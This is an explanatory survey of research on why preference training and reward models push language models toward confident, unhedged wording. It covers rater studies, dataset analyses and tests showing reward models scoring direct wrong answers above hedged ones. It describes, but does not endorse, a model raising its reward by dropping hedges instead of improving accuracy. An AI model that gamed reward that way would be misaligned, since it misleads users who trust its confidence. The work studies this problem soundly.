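# Reward model bias toward confident answers and overconfident wording in language models

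## Stated confidence, internal confidence and preference training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often sound more certain than their accuracy warrants. One proposed cause is preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer they chose. People may choose confident answers over cautious ones even when the caution is justified.

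Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila, and the model answers Luganville. "It's Luganville" is a plain statement that doesn't indicate how sure the speaker is. "I'm 100% certain it's Luganville" adds a strengthener, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville" adds a hedge, which some papers call a weakener. Linguists call strengtheners and hedges epistemic markers. Readers treat the three answers very differently, even though all of them make the same mistake.

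In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people hard questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI agent's reply. Participants could rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on both plain statements and replies that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of hedged replies. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar task with bilingual speakers. Participants relied on English replies that expressed certainty 66% of the time, and on plain statements even more often.

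Readers take a plain statement as a confident one, and models usually write plain statements. The GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models of 2023 that Zhou and colleagues tested put an epistemic marker in only about 5% of their answers unless the prompt encouraged one. Training can therefore make a model sound overconfident just by removing hedges, without teaching it to write "certainly".

### Three things called confidence

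Papers use "the model's confidence" for three different quantities.

*Stated confidence*, or verbal confidence, is the certainty that a model's output expresses, as a number or in words. Researchers usually ask the model for a score from 0 to 100, a probability next to the answer, or a choice from a list of labels such as "fairly confident". To study wording in free text, they count epistemic markers instead. Zhou and colleagues matched text against 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges that they had collected from model outputs, while *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a language model to pick out the hedges.

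These methods agree only weakly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small open models in three formats: a 0–100 score, five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass. The highest correlation between any two formats was 0.25. Of the 15,000 numerical scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet in about 27% of those high-scoring cases, the model passed when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Under those rules, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that acted on a confidence of 90% would never pass. A stated score depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it is risky to read it as a fixed property of the model.

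*Token-probability confidence* is based on the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it produces text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For short trivia answers, they used a variant called P(True), in which they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Alternatively, researchers can sample, say, ten answers to the same question and measure how much they agree.

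Chatbot users normally don't see the probability a model assigns to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues give an invented example in which the model assigns its wrong answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads its fluent explanation puts the chance that it is correct at 0.95. Participants in their study also tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence without any gain in accuracy.

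Token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of confidence, because they depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token probability of the same answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. A claim that a model was "internally 70% sure" therefore means little unless it specifies the text that preceded the answer.

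An *internal correctness signal* is information in the model's hidden activations, the numbers that each layer computes while it processes text, that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe. They record activations on many questions, label each answer right or wrong, fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label, and test it on questions they held back. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it when it states its confidence. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the stated confidence changes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Google's Gemma 3 27B.

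Interpreting a probe result requires checking what the probe was trained to predict and whether it has found anything beyond the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. This is related to correctness but isn't the same thing, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. In 9 of their 11 factual-recall tests, the probe did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the question, at the layer where the probe first became informative.

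The three quantities can differ within a single answer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model with a token-probability confidence of 60% about who invented the steam engine and when. The model answers, "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712," without expressing any uncertainty.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% turn out right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

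ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which 6 are right, and ten at 60%, of which 5 are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that one forecasting model's predictions were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%.

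If the first model instead states 55% for all twenty answers, its ECE falls to 0, because it got 11 of 20 (55%) right. But the user can no longer use the earlier numbers as a weak hint about which answers to trust.

This shows up in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. With the constant 55%, every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The original 90% and 60% confidences score about 0.55, so they separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than the constant does, and their ECE is much worse.

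On 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues could compare the signals directly, stated confidence, after they had rescaled it against known results, had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). But it had about half the resolution, which measures how well a signal separates answers of different accuracy. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the models' overall success rate. The comparison can also depend on the measurement choices described above. Kim and Kang found an average AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence, while token probabilities averaged 0.57 when measured after a bare question and 0.76 when measured after the original prompt.

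If training adds ten points to every stated confidence, ECE can get much worse while AUROC stays the same, and subtracting ten points would fix the problem. But if it pushes nearly every stated confidence up to 90 or 100, the ranking of answers by confidence is also lost, and rescaling the numbers can't recover it.

### How preference training works

To build a chat model, developers first train a *base model* to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers, which produces the *SFT model* (for supervised fine-tuning). Preference training follows. The main way to find out which stage introduced a behavior is to compare the model before and after each stage.

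In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a single score R. As Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, it typically starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the layer that outputs token probabilities swapped for one that outputs a number. Training minimizes the pairwise loss

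−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) is the probability, according to the reward model, that a rater would make the choice the rater in fact made. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher the loss is about 0.13; if the two scores are equal it is 0.69; if the chosen response scores 2 points lower it is about 2.13. Training therefore widens the gap in the direction of the raters' choices.

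The reward model's training loss depends only on which of two responses raters preferred, not why. If raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge and pick the unhedged one 54 times in 100, the loss is lowest when the unhedged answer scores log(54/46), or about 0.16 points, higher. Unless the pairs also teach the reward model to tell warranted hedges from unwarranted ones, a hedge lowers the score by that amount whether the answer is right or wrong.

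The developers then train the language model itself to produce responses with high scores, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A penalty holds it near its starting point. In outline, training maximizes the average of

R(response) − β log(π(response) / π₀(response))

where π is the probability of the response under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty.

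Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model. For the model that maximizes the objective above, the reward of a response equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so developers can use β log(π/π₀) in place of R in the pairwise loss. A DPO model thus implies a reward of its own, and Leng and colleagues could test one for bias in the same way as an ordinary reward model.

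In AI feedback, a language model picks the better response instead of a person. The rest of the process can stay the same, but any bias against hedging in the choices must then come from that model, which may have learned it from its own preference training.

### Four links that can fail separately

DeVilling gives the strongest version of the reward explanation, arguing that RLHF rewards the impression of reliability and creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". The paper is a philosophical argument with no measurements of its own, and this claim is too strong. When Leng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO, accuracy generally rose even as calibration got worse, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that ignores truth altogether. The more defensible claim is that confident wording earns additional reward, separate from any reward for correctness.

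That claim is really a chain of four:

1. Human raters mark down hedged answers, even when the hedge is deserved.
2. Reward models trained on the raters' choices learn to do the same.
3. Training against those scores changes the model's wording: hedges disappear and stated confidence goes up.
4. The uncertainty that the model represents internally changes as well.

Zhou and colleagues trace overconfidence to human raters' bias against expressions of uncertainty, but raters can also prefer unhedged answers without any such bias. If a model hedges mostly when it is wrong, as it should, raters will prefer its unhedged answers because they are more often correct. Separating the two explanations requires comparing answers that are identical except for the hedge.

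A reward model can also favour confidence that no rater ever judged. Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to responses with a high confidence number attached, but they also note that preference datasets generally lack prompts that ask for such numbers. The bias therefore probably didn't come from rated pairs in which "Confidence: 9" beat "Confidence: 2". Later work sometimes treats the bias as settled. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), for example, bases part of its argument on the claim that reward models penalize hedged correct answers, and cites earlier papers for that claim rather than testing it.

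A reward model that favors confident answers doesn't necessarily make the language model trained with it sound more confident. The bias may be small compared with the reward for a good answer, or the penalty for moving away from the starting model may keep the wording from changing much. If nearly all the example answers in supervised fine-tuning were unhedged, that stage may have removed most of the hedges before any reward model was used. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model doesn't show which of these happened.

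The explanation could be right about a model's wording but wrong about its internal uncertainty. On one reading, preference training changes only what the model writes, and the model carries as much information about its likely errors as before. A probe for correctness should then work about as well on the preference-trained model as on the SFT model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this reading. After RLHF, models made explicit claims far more often, and the increase was largest where their measured internal belief in the claim was low.

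On the other reading, preference training changes the represented uncertainty, which is the model's own estimate of whether it is right, and the confident wording roughly matches the new estimate. In that case, a probe should lose accuracy during preference training, or at least a probe fitted before training should give inflated confidence afterwards.

Preference training can change some measures of a model's confidence and not others, and token probabilities are the measure most likely to cause confusion. Preference training acts directly on the probabilities of whole responses, so it can concentrate them on a single answer while the hidden activations still separate right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at token probabilities would then conclude that the model had become more confident, while one who looked only at a probe of the activations would conclude that nothing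 had changed. If the activations still carry this information, developers can try to train the model to put it into words. If preference training has erased it, they would have to change that training or supply the information again from outside.

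## How human raters judge hedged and assertive answers

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 provide the main early evidence on whether human raters mark down hedged answers, though developers have since replaced the models studied. Both suggest that raters judge hedged text less favorably, but neither had raters choose between two answers that differed only in the hedge.

### Changing the tone with hidden instructions

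In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used instructions to change how assertive models sounded. Five models, including Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and Cohere's Command 52B, summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it didn't know the topic. Another asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer from someone very knowledgeable. A third asked for simple language, a fourth asked for complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction. Raters saw the outputs but not the instructions.

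Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged 1,500 outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked which kinds of error each output contained, and the third rated assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. They left out refusals, which raters find hard to score for errors. The share of outputs with a factual error came out very differently:

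| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found that the assertive outputs were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain a factual error, but crowdworkers judged them less than a third as likely as the cautious ones to contain one. Tone may not explain all of this difference, because the cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and errors in a confident, detailed output may take longer to find.

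The crowdworkers who looked for errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. They also seem to have judged facts partly by their overall impression. As an attention check in an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

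The group that scored quality had even less reason to check facts, because it was told to use whatever criteria seemed important. This is closer to how people usually produce preference data. In the earlier experiment on 900 outputs, refusing a request lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did, even though the analysis counted only errors that other crowdworkers had noticed.

Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), and cautious outputs got the worst scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may prefer assertive text, or they may perceive good text as more assertive. The rating form makes it harder to tell which, because it asked about assertiveness under the heading "Persuasiveness", with the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" Someone who thinks an answer is good will probably find it persuasive too.

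Setting the tone in advance through hidden instructions doesn't settle the direction of cause and effect, because the cautious instruction changed much more than the tone. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and some of the remaining answers were worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. A rater might give that answer a low score because it describes the wrong drink, rather than because it hedges.

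Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given quality score, raters judged Llama 2 the most assertive of the models compared and Command 52B the least. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without the same reinforcement learning, so RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness by more than its quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, since the two models also differ in their base models and training data. Command's results still show that an answer can score well without sounding especially assertive.

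### Hedges in preference datasets

Researchers can also study raters through choices they have already made. Zhou and colleagues counted epistemic markers in four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two came from OpenAI and one, HH-RLHF, from Anthropic. The fourth has "Synthetic" in its name, so people may not have made all of the choices in it.

Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners also appeared in more of the rejected texts (2.95%) than the chosen ones (2.72%), although Zhou and colleagues had expected the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

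In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than toward certainty. Choices like these would teach a model to drop hedges but not to add strengtheners, which fits the plain statements that chat models mostly write.

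Hedges were about 12% more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, and strengtheners were about 8% more common. Raters seem to have preferred text without either. The evidence that they disliked hedges in particular comes mostly from the direct comparison between hedged and strengthened text.

Detecting the markers is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues built their list from answers to multiple-choice questions, and they warn that it may need changes for other kinds of text. In a summary, for instance, "might" can describe the doubts of a person in the original text. People also don't fully agree on what counts as certain language. When Rathi and colleagues had people label how certain some model responses sounded, an individual annotator matched the agreed label between 79% and 93% of the time, depending on the set of responses. Random labeling mistakes would make the differences look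 smaller than they are.

More seriously, the count doesn't control for answer quality, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse.

More recently, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Some of the features concern hedging or certainty:

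| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions, not uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on personal circumstances | +1 |
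| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative instead of assertive language | +3 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

Several of these effects look larger than anything in Zhou and colleagues' counts. On LMArena, where people vote between two models' responses, responses with a cautious framing did 21 points worse. But most of the features combine hedging with a failure to answer. For example, the feature "expresses uncertainty instead of answering" doesn't cover "Port Vila, I think", which hedges but does answer. The feature closest to tentative wording alone, from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, has a small positive effect. Raters in that dataset cared much more about whether a response went along with a harmful request.

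Raters' preferences also depend on the topic. PRISM asked people to talk with models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Its raters marked down responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, and also responses that asserted definitive opinions. They marked down responses that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic the most (−14 points). They seem to have wanted a balanced answer with some substance, which is hard to describe as a general preference for confidence.

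Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Raters are therefore less likely to have rejected hedged answers for being wrong, but the data also excludes many of the questions for which calibration is easiest to define. The effects are correlations, and in HH-RLHF the features account for only 30% of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieves.

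A correlation can still shape a model, because training picks up whatever predicts the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues point out that raters for HH-RLHF may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their choices to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether.

### Confidence as a cue to accuracy

A rater who can't check the facts can reasonably favor confident answers if they are more often right, as they were in 2023. Zhou and colleagues put 284 four-option multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models, using 49 different prompts, most of which asked for expressions of certainty or uncertainty. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. The strengthened answers were still badly overconfident, since almost half of them were wrong.

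To see how useful the cue is, suppose a rater compares one strengthened answer and one hedged answer, and suppose that whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. The possible outcomes are:

- only the strengthened answer is right: 0.53 × 0.68 ≈ 0.36
- only the hedged answer is right: 0.47 × 0.32 ≈ 0.15
- both are right: 0.53 × 0.32 ≈ 0.17
- both are wrong: 0.47 × 0.68 ≈ 0.32

Exactly one answer is right in about 51% of pairs. In those pairs, a rater who knows nothing about the subject but always picks the strengthened answer is right about 71% of the time (0.36 / 0.51), compared with 50% for random guessing.

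The independence assumption is crude, because two answers to the same question are often right or wrong together. The 53% and 32% figures also pool different models and prompts. If the more accurate models used more strengtheners, some of the gap reflects differences between models, and the cue would be weaker for a rater comparing two answers from the same model.

A preference for accuracy can easily look like a bias against hedging. Suppose a rater always knows the right answer and has no opinion about wording. This rater picks the right answer when there is exactly one and flips a coin otherwise. Given the same numbers, the strengthened answer would win about 60% of the time (0.36 plus half of 0.49), a wider gap than Zhou and colleagues found between hedged and strengthened text in the preference datasets. Those datasets contain other models and tasks, so the 60% can't be applied to them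 directly, but a gap the size of the one in the datasets could arise without any bias against hedges.

Relying on confidence is sensible for a rater but bad for training. A rater who always picks the strengthened answer chooses a confidently wrong one in 47% of pairs. In most of those pairs both answers are wrong, but the hedged one at least signaled uncertainty. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, not why, so it learns that confident wording earns a higher score.

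The language model can then raise its score by getting more answers right or by leaving out hedges, which is easier. Leaving out every hedge doesn't change its accuracy, but it makes doubtful answers read like reliable ones. Raters could treat hedges as a sign of error only because the model had hedged more often when it was wrong, and training on the raters' choices removes that difference.

Readers don't necessarily notice when this happens, because they trust plain statements about as much as strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues also ran longer versions of their trivia experiment, in which new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up.

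When the AI agent used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time, on questions they were unlikely to be able to answer themselves. In another version, the agent gave five confident wrong answers within the first 20 rounds, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time. They made the right decision in 76% of the first 20 rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the agent's wording again matched its accuracy in those later rounds. Players whose agent instead hedged five right answers recovered almost completely, from 66% right decisions to 98%. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to keep out spammers, so these figures may overstate how well people judge such answers.

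The game measures reliance, which is different from preference. A player who reads "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville" and decides to look it up has used the hedge well and might rate the agent highly for including it.

A newer experiment, in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), also suggests that people can use hedges well if they are in the right places. It measured how often people accepted an AI system's turns in a joint task. When the experimenters hedged every incorrect turn and no correct ones, acceptance of incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. When the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty instead, they appeared on 29 incorrect turns and 13 correct ones, and had no significant effect. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the incorrect turns that were hedged and by about 18 points across all correct turns.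 If those drops are real, the system's own hedges reduced trust in it about as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Research on human advisers suggests that people dislike some expressions of uncertainty but not others. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 participants across 11 studies received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

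As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability, or saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they more often picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice. However, they disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the same research.

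In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, participants favored the adviser's forecast more when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

If this carries over to language models, raters may object to only some kinds of hedges. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville" makes the model sound unsure. "There's about a 60% chance that it's Luganville" expresses just as much doubt, but sounds like it comes from someone who has weighed the evidence. Counting both simply as hedges would miss this difference. Developers might also be able to train models to express doubt in the second way without losing raters' approval.

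These results may not apply to questions with known answers, because the participants were getting advice about uncertain events, for which a good adviser should give a probability. The capital of Vanuatu is a known fact, so an adviser who gives a probability for it reveals that they don't know it. Other experiments with human experts also point in the opposite direction. Rude (2023) lists several in which overly precise predictions may have made experts more credible, and others in which ranges did no harm or even helped. Rude suggests that the two sets of findings might be consistent if people's reactions depend on what kind of uncertainty they think the expert is expressing.

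Raters also gave accuracy more weight when their task had them check for errors first. Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores from people who had just checked for errors with scores from people who hadn't. The first group's scores corresponded more closely to the errors in almost every category.

Preference training may add unnecessary hedges as well as remove useful ones, depending on what developers ask raters to reward. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. The resulting model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a fairly clear answer. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because the instruction led labelers to reward hedged outputs and the reward model learned that preference, but they did not run an experiment to test this.

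## How reward models and AI judges score hedges and confidence

A reward model learns from raters' choices, but it can weaken or exaggerate their preferences about hedges. Reward models are easier to test than people because researchers can have the model score the same answer with and without a hedge, then compare the scores.

### What a fair scorer would do

A dislike of hedges is only a bias if the hedges deserve better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that is capable of a task should rank four versions of an answer. For the capital of Vanuatu, the order from best to worst would be:

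1. Right and direct: "The answer is Port Vila."
2. Right and hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Port Vila."
3. Wrong and hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Luganville."
4. Wrong and direct: "The answer is Luganville."

Ties are acceptable, so a reward model that looked only at the city and ignored the wording would also pass.

Comparing the direct and hedged versions of a wrong answer reveals the most about this bias. Suppose a reward model adds q points for a right answer and deducts h points for a hedge, whether or not the answer is right. The direct right answer then scores q, the hedged right answer q − h, the direct wrong answer 0 and the hedged wrong answer −h. This correctly puts the direct right answer first and the hedged right answer above the hedged wrong one. But it also puts the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, which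 is backwards. If h is larger than q, the direct wrong answer even beats the hedged right one. A test that used only right answers would miss the problem, because a fair reward model would also score the direct version higher.

Turning the deduction into a bonus doesn't help, since hedged right answers would then beat direct ones. A hedge has to cost something when the answer is right (call this a) and earn something when it is wrong (call this b). If a language model has a probability p of being right, hedging changes its average reward by

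(1 − p)b − pa

which is positive when p is below b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, hedging pays whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. If a is three times b, hedging pays only when the chance of being right is below 25%. With a flat deduction the average change is −h at every value of p, so hedging never pays, even for a wild guess.

The fair ordering does not specify the sizes of a and b, so a reward model can satisfy it and still encourage too few or too many hedges.

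### Two early tests

Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model and the preference datasets behind it. They had the model score answers to questions about countries' capitals, worded with 30 phrasings that language models often use. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with added expressions of confidence 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86.

Under the pairwise formula for reward models, a difference of 5.9 points corresponds to a predicted probability of about 99.7% that raters would choose the plain text. In the datasets, raters chose plain text only 9% more often than hedged text.

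The test itself may explain much of this exaggeration. Zhou and colleagues describe the scored response as the epistemic marker alone, such as "I think it's", without the name of a city. (They also refer to 183 question-answer pairs, so it isn't entirely clear how much text followed the marker.) A response without an answer is neither right nor wrong, so it can't show how the reward model treats a warranted hedge. The bias was much milder when Fein and colleagues later gave the same reward model complete sentences. The model preferred the direct version of a wrong answer in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the question set.

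Responses with strengtheners also scored 3.2 points below plain ones, more than half the gap between plain and hedged responses. People in the trivia experiment relied on plain and strengthened responses about equally, so the reward model wasn't simply reproducing people's trust.

Leng and colleagues tested numbers instead of words. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). They then added a prompt that asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and attached a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. They made four comparisons:

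- **Original pairs:** the chosen response against the rejected one, with no confidence score.
- **Reversed confidence:** the chosen response with a low score against the rejected one with a high score.
- **Same chosen response:** one copy with a high score against one with a low score.
- **Same rejected response:** one copy with a high score against one with a low score.

The comparisons used ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and the reward implied by Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with DPO. Both models usually preferred the chosen response in the original pairs. When the confidence scores were reversed, they preferred the rejected response much more often, even though the two responses in a pair tend to differ clearly in length, tone and correctness. When the same response appeared with a high score and a low score, both models consistently preferred the high-score version,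 whether the response was chosen or rejected in the original pair.

A reward model can fairly favor the high confidence score on a chosen response, because a good answer deserves confidence. The problem is the last comparison, which corresponds to the two wrong answers in the fair ordering. The match isn't exact, because RewardBench covers chat and safety as well as reasoning. An accurate chat response can be worse than the alternative just for being dull, and a high confidence score on it isn't an error.

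The Tulu result reflects a change in what the model tends to write more directly than the ArmoRM result does. A DPO model's implied reward depends on how much more likely a response is after training than it was in the starting model. If "Confidence: 9" earns a higher implied reward than "Confidence: 2" after the same answer, DPO has shifted the odds toward the higher number.

Leng and colleagues acknowledge that reward models rarely see numerical confidence scores in training. A reward model therefore has to extrapolate, and it may be reacting to the number instead of the confidence the number expresses. Fein and colleagues replaced the 0–10 scale with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" because they found that some reward models had biases involving particular numbers.

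The result still matters for developers who ask for confidence scores during training, because the reward model will then push those scores up. But it is weak evidence about why language models leave "I think" out of ordinary prose. Unlike confidence scores, verbal hedges do occur in preference data, appearing in roughly one in twenty texts in the datasets Zhou and colleagues examined.

### Hedged answers in newer reward models

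Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models on complete answers that were either right or wrong and either direct or hedged, which the earlier work had not done. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

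The questions came from four sets: grade-school math (GSM8K), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with especially plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench). Each direct version was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and each hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The first two columns below give the range across the four sets, and the last gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the right answer was hedged.

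| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged right answer to direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 |

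A fair scorer would never fall below 50% in the first column. The reward models fell below 50% in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, often by a wide margin. On the math questions, the leaderboard's top model gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score less than 1% of the time.

The second column is more worrying because it compares right answers with wrong ones. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the reward model preferred the direct wrong answer more often than the hedged right one. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. For the top Skywork model, the figures imply a drop from roughly 73% to 46%, which is below chance. The OpenAssistant model lost the least, but its accuracy was already about 50% without hedges.

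The one exception in the first column is the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version 63% of the time. It also scored hedged right answers above direct wrong ones 78% of the time. A reward model can therefore come close to the fair ordering without special correction on at least one set of questions, although the same model failed badly on math.

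### Could a hedge be fair evidence of an error?

A reward model often can't determine whether an answer is correct. If hedged answers were wrong more often in its training data, it could reasonably give them lower scores, as a human rater might. Comparing its scores for the same answer with and without a hedge doesn't rule this out, because the model scores each response separately and can't use the fact that both give the same answer.

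This explanation also makes the 22.6-point loss look less damning. In that comparison, Fein and colleagues hedged only the right answer, so any scorer that treated hedges as evidence of a wrong answer was bound to lose accuracy, even if doing so worked well on natural text.

But if hedges affected scores only because the reward model couldn't tell which answers were right, they should matter less when it can. Fein and colleagues provide a partial check by separating the questions on which a reward model ranked the unhedged right answer correctly from those on which it did not. In the first group, the model should score the right answer higher without a hedge. In the second, it has in effect treated the right answer as wrong, so it should score the hedged version higher.

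The top Skywork model barely distinguished between the two groups. On MMLU, it preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second. Only the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA clearly reversed its preference, from 85% to 24%.

These percentages include both narrow and wide wins, so the size of the penalty for hedging may have varied more than they suggest. A reward model can also be wrong about an answer without being uncertain. Still, a scorer that relied on hedges only when it couldn't otherwise judge an answer shouldn't favor the direct version almost every time.

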